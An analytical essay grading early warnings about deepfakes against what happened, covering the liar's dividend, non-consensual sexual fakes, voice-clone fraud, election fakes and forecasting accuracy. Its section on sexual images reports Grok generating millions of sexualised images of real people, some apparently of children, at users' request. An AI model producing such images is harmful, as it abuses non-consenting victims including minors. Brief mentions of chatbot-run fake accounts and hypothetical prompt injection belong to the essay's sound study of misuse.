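In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested what happens when a politician falsely claims that a true story is fake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about one of four real scandals from either a written report or a video. Some then read a response in which the politician made this claim. One version suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, while another blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

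Against written reports, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, and at least as much as a plain denial. Supporters of both parties responded. The claims mostly failed against video, though blaming opponents helped in one experiment. In a further test, a fact-check eliminated the benefit.

This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from *Deep Fakes*. Chesney and Citron worried about people denying authentic video and audio, but false denials were least effective against that kind of evidence. They also generally did not reduce trust in the media. Politicians were using the tactic before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues mention Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

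The experiments came out in February 2024, before programs that make convincing video from a written description became widely available. People may find it easier to doubt a video now, and some have tried to exploit this. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Musk might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and did not accept it. In September 2025 Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-made, although White House staff had reportedly confirmed that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, maybe he would have to just blame AI.

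### Sexual images

Most people who made deepfakes were making pornography, while politicians worried about elections. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the Dutch security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018. Of these, 96 percent were pornographic videos made without the subject's consent, all of them showing women. The four largest websites devoted to them had more than 134 million views. In 2023 Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, counted 95,820 videos, 98 percent of them pornographic. The two counts may have used different methods, so the sixfold increase is only a rough estimate.

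Images spread faster than videos because they are easier to make. *Vilify, Ridicule, Disinform* (Schwieter and Gandhi, 2024) reports that sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X in January 2024 before the company removed them. People who were not famous were targets too. In 2025, the child-protection group Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with fake nude images, and one in seventeen had been a target.

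The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of invented people and of users who had asked for pictures of themselves, so the number made without consent was lower. Even a tenth of the total would be about twenty times the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found on the whole web in 2019. X first limited the feature to paying users. After several governments had threatened or taken action, it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

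Writers from 2017 to 2019 gave uneven attention to the use of fabricated video for sexual exploitation. Chessen and boyd were writing before Reddit users started swapping faces in pornography, and Yeung's subject was biased data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the topic one paragraph, which presents the videos as an early sign that people might stop trusting recordings and as an example of how websites can control a technology. The fake videos in its political scenarios show state leaders, not private people. Chesney and Citron did much better. *Deep Fakes* lists sexual exploitation before elections among the harms, and predicts that most victims will be women and that some of the fakes will be meant to terrorise them.

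Federal lawmakers also addressed political deepfakes first. In December 2019, according to Meneses, Trump signed the first federal law on deepfakes, which required a report on their use by foreign powers and notice to Congress of any that targeted American elections. A federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes did not follow until May 2025. California addressed both political and sexual deepfakes in two laws that took effect in early 2020.

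### Fraud

The first well-known theft using a cloned voice took place in March 2019, while the warnings were still appearing. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company, and transferred €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, provided the evidence that software had imitated the voice, but did not identify the thieves.

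In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which the thieves had apparently recorded in advance. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million, roughly a hundred times the loss in 2019.

Criminals also target families. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a Senate committee about a call in which a man claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. She was sure the voice she heard crying for help was her daughter's, but her daughter was safe. Nobody has shown that the voice was a clone. Such reports generally have this problem, because a frightened parent on a bad phone line may mistake any crying girl for her own. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, one in ten said that someone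 had tried an AI voice scam on them. Some of them were presumably mistaken, and McAfee has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against fraud.

Overall losses are very uncertain. Resemble AI, which makes both voice-cloning and detection software, put losses from deepfake fraud at more than $200 million in the first three months of 2025. Such a count depends on which cases reach the press, and a few thefts the size of Arup's would make up much of the total.

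Chesney and Citron wrote only a few sentences about this kind of crime. They expected blackmail with fake recordings, and false kidnapping claims backed by a copy of the victim's voice. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI gave fraud more space, mostly in the form of automated phishing. One of its scenarios ends by suggesting that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video call. The intelligence agencies' 2019 sentence was only about influence campaigns.

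### The grades

The table separates what happened from when it happened and whether it had the predicted effect.

| Warning | Did it happen? | When? | Predicted effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in the 2018 and 2020 US elections (Farid) | Yes | From 2024 on any scale | None specified | Came true late |
| Highly realistic fakes of state leaders (2018 report) | Yes | A crude one in 2022, a better one in 2024 | None specified | Came true late |
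| A well-timed fake decides an election (Chesney and Citron) | Well-timed fakes, yes | 2023 and 2024 | Not shown | Attempted without the predicted effect |
| Liars escape blame by calling real recordings fake (Chesney and Citron) | People try it | Before 2018, and since | Mostly fails against video | Attempted without the predicted effect |
| Adversaries "probably" try deepfakes or similar fakes (US Intelligence Community) | Yes | 2020 | None specified | Came true |
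| The greatest threat comes from home (FPRI) | Domestic fakes are common | By 2024 | No count by origin | Cannot be scored |
| Sexual fakes, mostly of women (Chesney and Citron) | Yes | Already in 2017 | Severe harm to victims | Came true |
| Impostors in video calls (2018 report) | Yes, but with recordings instead of chatbots | 2024 | Victims trusted them | Came true in another form |

The intelligence agencies' forecast came true early because it covered false images, such as the AI-made portraits on the fake news site Peace Data in 2020. A forecast of 55 to 80 percent for something that happens gets a Brier score between 0.20 and 0.04, where 0 is perfect. That is a good result, though the forecast was easier to get right because it predicted only an attempt.

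A fake could still decide an election as close as some American ones, as Chesney and Citron warned. Slovakia's election does support their weaker claim that fakes would cast doubt on results, although the doubt came mostly from commentators who assumed the deepfake had influenced the vote.

Chesney and Citron deserve less credit for foresight on sexual images than the grade implies, because a Reddit forum for such videos had gathered more than 100,000 users before they wrote. But they recognized the importance of the problem when most others who warned about deepfakes were focused on fake videos of presidents.

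## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

Chesney and Citron were right that people would use fabricated video to abuse women, but nobody has shown that a deepfake has decided an election. They made both predictions in the same article about the same technology, so the difference in accuracy must lie in how they reasoned from the technology to each harm. The other early writers used much the same few arguments. There are too few graded warnings to rank these arguments statistically, but comparing a success and a failure of each gives a fair idea of when to trust it.

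### Old abuses in new systems

In the 2017 talk, boyd reasoned from old tricks, such as the campaign against Rick Santorum's search results, to new targets. This predicted well who would try to manipulate chatbots, but not how they would do it, since they have mostly used live search instead of training data.

Yeung reasoned in the same way about electoral maps, but people who draw unfair districts need accurate data. An existing abuse shows that people have a motive, but the new system may not make the abuse any easier.

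### Falling costs

Chessen and OpenAI expected propaganda to increase as writing became cheaper, and it did. Gartner's analysts started from the same premise and predicted that by 2022 most people would consume more false information than true. Their estimate was too high by a factor of almost fifty.

Making a message is only part of the cost of getting it to people. Suppose a campaign spends $15,000 on making an advertisement and $485,000 on showing it. If AI cuts the production cost to $50, the campaign saves about 3 percent of the total. American campaigns still paid heavily for an audience in 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, which is suspiciously small and may partly reflect how few AI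 advertisements anyone identified that year.

Sexual fakes are different because their makers don't have to work to find an audience, which may be the victim's own classmates. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery online. The charity assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better searching may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes that came to light in August 2024 involved more than 500 schools, and over 80 percent of the suspects police identified were minors.

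Fraud needs to fool only a few people, sometimes a single employee. Predictions based on the falling cost of making fakes were therefore most accurate where making the fake had been the main obstacle, and least accurate where the main obstacle was getting people to see it.

### From a demonstration to an attack

Lyrebird's software could already copy Donald Trump's voice in 2017, and by March 2019 thieves had apparently used a cloned voice to steal €220,000. Stop signs altered to fool image classifiers were just as famous in 2017, but there is no well-known case of anyone using one to crash a car.

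The voice demonstration tested the real target, because criminals also have to fool human listeners. Researchers mostly tested the road signs on classifiers they had built themselves. Thieves can also make money by imitating a chief executive, while few people gain anything from a crash at a junction.

The experiments with backdoors in language models resemble the road signs, because the researchers supplied the training data themselves.

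### From ability to effect

A sexual fake can hurt the victim as soon as someone publishes it, even if nobody believes it. A fake meant to decide an election has to look real, reach many voters, convince them and change how they vote, and the race has to be close enough for those votes to matter. If each of these five conditions has a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all five is about 17 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent. People tend to miss this when they read a scenario, because each step sounds plausible when it follows from the last one.

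The 2026 midterms were another test of the chain. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race. Deck found that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the AI advertisements, and Republicans lost races at every level that year. But an advertisement may have won some votes for a candidate who lost anyway, so Talarico's win is only weak evidence that the ads didn't sway voters.

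Experiments with ordinary advertising are more convincing. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes one that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements had only small effects on turnout. A single fake video would need a much larger effect to swing most elections.

### Reasoning from 2016

After the Internet Research Agency's campaign, the US intelligence agencies correctly predicted that foreign states would keep running influence operations and would probably try deepfakes.

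Many writers expected the next danger to look like the last one. According to Meneses, the basic fear before the 2020 election was that deepfakes would play the part fake news had played in 2016. That led people to look for foreign, political fakes just before a vote, while sexual deepfakes and the first frauds using faked voices were already happening.

Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific kind of threat, 276 (71 percent) were about videos of public figures, and one was about sexual images that people make of their peers. Ten of the 13 best-known test datasets also consisted of public figures' faces.

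Some of this imbalance has little to do with how dangerous anyone thought each use was. Researchers find it easier to publish when they use the same test material as everybody else, and nobody can lawfully share a collection of child abuse images. A fake of a president also gets more press coverage than a fake of a schoolgirl. Raza's keyword search covered computer security conferences thinly, so the true imbalance may be smaller. Raza also traces the focus on politicians partly to Chesney and Citron, which is a little unfair, since their list puts sexual exploitation before elections.

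### Who the attacker is

Most of the early writers imagined an outsider trying to get something into the system. That describes the Pravda network, the pranksters on Reddit and the spammers who misreported mail to Gmail.

The focus on outside attackers does not fit the known cases of deliberate bias, which came from insiders. Similarly, writers worried about political fakes from Moscow, but American campaigns and their allies bought most of the AI advertisements that Americans saw in 2026. According to Daepp and colleagues, political users of AI in India mainly wanted to persuade people, not to deceive them.

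Several contributors to the 2018 report worked in computer security, where the usual problem is keeping intruders out. This may explain some of the report's emphasis on outsiders. Asking who could cause the same harm just by changing a setting would have identified insiders.

### Do attackers use the cheapest method that works?

Sceptics often explain the failed warnings by saying that attackers use the easiest method that works. Hany Farid had expected deepfakes in the 2018 midterms. In NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (October 2020), Farid compared the deepfake to a bazooka and selective video editing to a slingshot, and said that "the slingshot works".

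Later elections mostly fit the rule. The political scientist Sarah Kreps reports in *Artificial Intelligence and elections* that the Indian fact-checking site Boom found AI-made misinformation in only 12 of its 258 fact-checks of the 2024 election. During Taiwan's election the same year, China relied more on slanted stories and local intermediaries than on deepfakes.

The rule would have been wrong about fake profile pictures. Stolen photographs are free, but propagandists switched to AI-made faces, which are harder to trace. Suppose an account is worth $10 to its operator if it survives. With a stolen photograph, 40 percent of accounts get caught. With a generated face, which costs 10 cents, 10 percent do. The expected values are

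stolen photograph: 0.6 × $10 = $6.00

generated face: 0.9 × $10 − $0.10 = $8.90

Hwang missed that AI, the more expensive method, is the better one. According to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, Hwang thought the Internet Research Agency did so well with cheap labour that it probably had little to gain from even small AI projects. In the same year, people linked to the agency gave their fake editors AI-made faces.

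The rule also fails for people who are not trying to get the most effect for their money. The Reddit users who swapped faces in 2017 wanted the videos themselves. The political consultant who faked Joe Biden's voice said he wanted to make a point, and a company like GoLaxy sells sophisticated technology.

The rule that attackers use the cheapest method that works gives different predictions as costs change. In 2020, crude editing was the cheapest way to make a misleading political video, so the rule predicted few deepfakes. By 2026, AI was often the cheapest way, so the rule predicted many. The rule can also be made to fit every case if an analyst decides what "works" after seeing what attackers chose. To test it, the analyst has to estimate the costs and the risk of exposure beforehand.

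### How the sceptics did

The security firm Nisos correctly predicted that deepfakes would not be widespread in the disinformation around the 2020 election. That may have been a minority view in 2019, but it was fairly common by May 2020, when CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* (2020) reported that experts agreed a fake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote.

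Robert Volkert of Nisos and Henry Ajder of Deeptrace looked at what people were buying, which few others had tried. For *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (2020), they examined more than 200 marketplaces, forums and channels in the less accessible parts of the internet and found one notable seller of deepfakes on the dark web. They concluded that criminals and propagandists were probably still better off with older methods, but expected both groups to turn to deepfakes as quality improved. One of their examples was a fraudster using a synthetic voice in real time. They were right about both the limited misuse of deepfakes in 2020 and the fraud that followed.

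Hwang's record is more mixed. In a July 2020 threat assessment for a research centre at Georgetown University, Hwang concluded that crude deepfakes would get easier to make but that detection could keep them "largely at bay". Hwang expected the greater threat over time to come from fakes that skilled groups made for a particular purpose. So far the documented harm has come mostly from ordinary tools that anyone can use. Detection did little about the sexual images, because they harm their victims even when viewers know they are fake. Even in the 2024 elections, Raza found that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detection software, exposed most of the political fakes. Some very good custom-made fakes might still be passing as genuine.

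Hwang's claim about data has aged worst. In the paper for NATO's centre two months earlier, Hwang wrote that a convincing fake needs a lot of footage of its target, which limits who can be faked. By 2023 free software could swap a face from a single photograph. But in the same paper Hwang warned that the fuss about deepfakes might distract people from swarms of chatbot accounts posing as believable individuals, and in 2025 Anthropic found a commercial service using Claude to run more than a hundred such accounts.

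According to Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to the sceptics, Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, thought the public had heard so much about deepfakes that nobody would fall for one. Several people have been fooled, including an employee who sent $25 million to thieves after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

#### The 2023 argument

After ChatGPT prompted new warnings, *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that AI would do little to increase the effect of misinformation through greater quantity, better quality or personalisation.

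They thought that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, since there was already far more of it than anyone read. On quality, they pointed out that AI can improve reliable news too. Let F be the amount of false news that people consume and R the amount of reliable news, and suppose AI increases them by f percent and r percent. False news gains more in absolute terms only if

f × F > r × R, or f / r > R / F

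If between 1 and 5 percent of the news people consume is false, R / F is between 19 and 99. This roughly matches their own estimate that the improvement in false news would have to be 20 to 100 times greater.

Their argument about quantity has held up well. About half of new web articles may now come from AI, but most of what Google shows its users does not. They were right that personalisation would add little, as the large British experiment later showed. They also warned that excessive alarm about politics could overshadow non-consensual pornography and scams, which is more or less what happened.

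Other parts of the argument predicted poorly. They wrote that language models held no direct information about their users, which would severely limit personalisation. Many chatbots now remember their users, and in one 2026 experiment people could import a file of their preferences from another AI. They also expected persuasion to remain difficult, based largely on evidence from political advertising. But a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions much more than a short message does, at least when researchers pay people to take part.

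In a footnote, they set aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation as "entirely speculative". Such chatbots are no longer speculative, although eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a friendly one had almost no effect on voters. They also saw no clear way for a chatbot's mistakes to spread through well-meaning users and do serious damage, but they didn't consider that people might plant false pages for chatbots to find.

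Simon and Altay looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that they had been right to be sceptical. They were judging their own position, but Kreps, who had earlier warned that AI threatened democracy, also found the warnings about 2024 overblown or at least premature.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes will not be widespread in 2020 election disinformation (Nisos) | Came true |
| Criminals will use deepfakes more as quality improves (Volkert and Ajder) | Came true |
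| Detection will keep crude deepfakes largely at bay (Hwang) | Has not happened |
| Custom-made deepfakes will be the greater threat (Hwang) | Has not happened |
| Swarms of believable false identities will talk to real users (Hwang) | Came true |
| Nobody will fall for a deepfake (Giles) | Has not happened |
| More false material will not mean much more consumption of it (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | Came true |
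| Personalisation will add little persuasion (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | Came true |

The sceptics were most accurate about how the public would behave and least accurate about what the technology would be unable to do.

### What forecasting research adds

Studies of old technology forecasts found a similar difference between technology and its use. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that about 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communications had been correct, but fewer than half of their forecasts in other fields had been. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were again more accurate than those about physical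 effects.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, and the warnings of 2017 to 2019 predicted fairly well what AI would be able to do. But these studies mainly measured whether a technology arrived, not what people did with it.

The best evidence on social and political forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15 percent of the time. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, especially on long-range questions. A warning that starts from a single premise, such as falling cost, has the same weakness.

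Good forecasters are also calibrated, which means that of the things they call 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. Nobody can measure this for a writer who says only that something "could" happen. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), Kent later asked the people who had agreed on those words what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

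Fairly fine distinctions between probabilities are also worth keeping. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 numerical forecasts to match the phrases that intelligence analysts use, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. By that standard, "probably" in the 2019 threat assessment was better than "could", but a number would have been better still.

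A strong forecasting record doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

#### Asking how it could have been worse

In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) suggest examining how past incidents could plausibly have turned out worse, without trying to predict anything.

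Researchers first sort the incidents by whether someone caused the harm on purpose and whether the danger arose before or after the system's release, then group similar cases. For each incident, they look for a worse version that would reach a chosen level of harm, which was loss of life in Aliman and colleagues' example. They drop the incident if they can't think of one within a set time. Finally, they write a scenario for each group using the incidents that remain.

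The method did well on sexual images. They kept software that "undresses" people, including minors, because it could drive a victim to suicide, and this kind of abuse has since grown enormously. But they dropped the group that contained voice-clone fraud, apparently because they could imagine no lethal version. A lower threshold for harm would have kept the fraud on their list. The later theft from Arup was far larger than the thefts they did include.

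Applying the method to Tay might also have led people to predict prompt injection. The incident would have been worse if the trolls had hidden their commands in something the chatbot read, and worse still if the chatbot could have sent money or email.

### Did the warnings prevent anything?

Someone whose warning doesn't come true can always say that the warning prevented the harm. Meneses quotes Paul Barrett of New York University, who thought the warnings about 2020 might have convinced would-be forgers that people would quickly expose their clips. Kreps lists preparation among the reasons little happened in 2024. Some officials had rehearsed their response to deepfakes, and several states had passed laws.

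Records of blocked attempts would be the most direct evidence. Meneses thinks it very likely that social networks' software stopped several deepfakes before anyone saw them, but gives no example. Twitter's summary of its work around the 2020 election reported that it had labelled 300,000 tweets as misleading. According to a Wired article that Meneses quotes, the summary did not mention deepfakes. If Twitter had blocked many, it would have had good reason to report that.

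Messages between forgers who gave up because of the warnings would also be good evidence. Volkert and Ajder read the forums where such people might have talked and found little demand for political or criminal deepfakes to begin with, but they thought fear of the police might keep buyers away from public markets.

Comparisons between places could also help test whether warnings and laws kept deepfakes out of American elections. If they did, deepfakes should have been more common in similar countries that had neither, or in the same country after a law lapsed. Deepfakes were also absent from Mexico's 2024 election, and Kreps suggests that outsiders had little reason to interfere there, which would explain the absence without warnings or laws.

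The Ukrainian government's 2022 warning about a fake surrender video has the best claim to have worked, because a real attempt followed it.

Warnings can also do harm. Kreps worries that too much talk of deepfakes may itself wear down people's trust in genuine news.

### A warning from 2018, rewritten

Brundage and colleagues warned of highly realistic videos in which state leaders seem to make inflammatory comments that they never made. To score this, a judge has to decide what counts as highly realistic, and there is no probability to compare with the result. The warning also combines two questions, whether someone would try and whether the fake would convince anyone. It could have read:

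- By February 28, 2023, someone will publish an AI-made or AI-altered video, intended to deceive, in which a serving head of state or government says something that he or she never said. Reuters, the Associated Press or AFP will report that it is fake. Probability: 80 percent.
- By the same date, a national government or a news organisation with a national audience will publicly treat such a video as genuine and later correct itself. Probability: 20 percent.

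The percentages are only illustrations. The second forecast replaces "highly realistic" with whether the video fooled people whose job is to check, which a judge can look up.

The first forecast came true with the Zelensky video of March 2022. The second counts as false because no well-known video met its condition in time. Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, where 0 is perfect. An alarmist who had put both at 80 percent would have scored 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. A sceptic who had put both at 20 percent would have had the same average.
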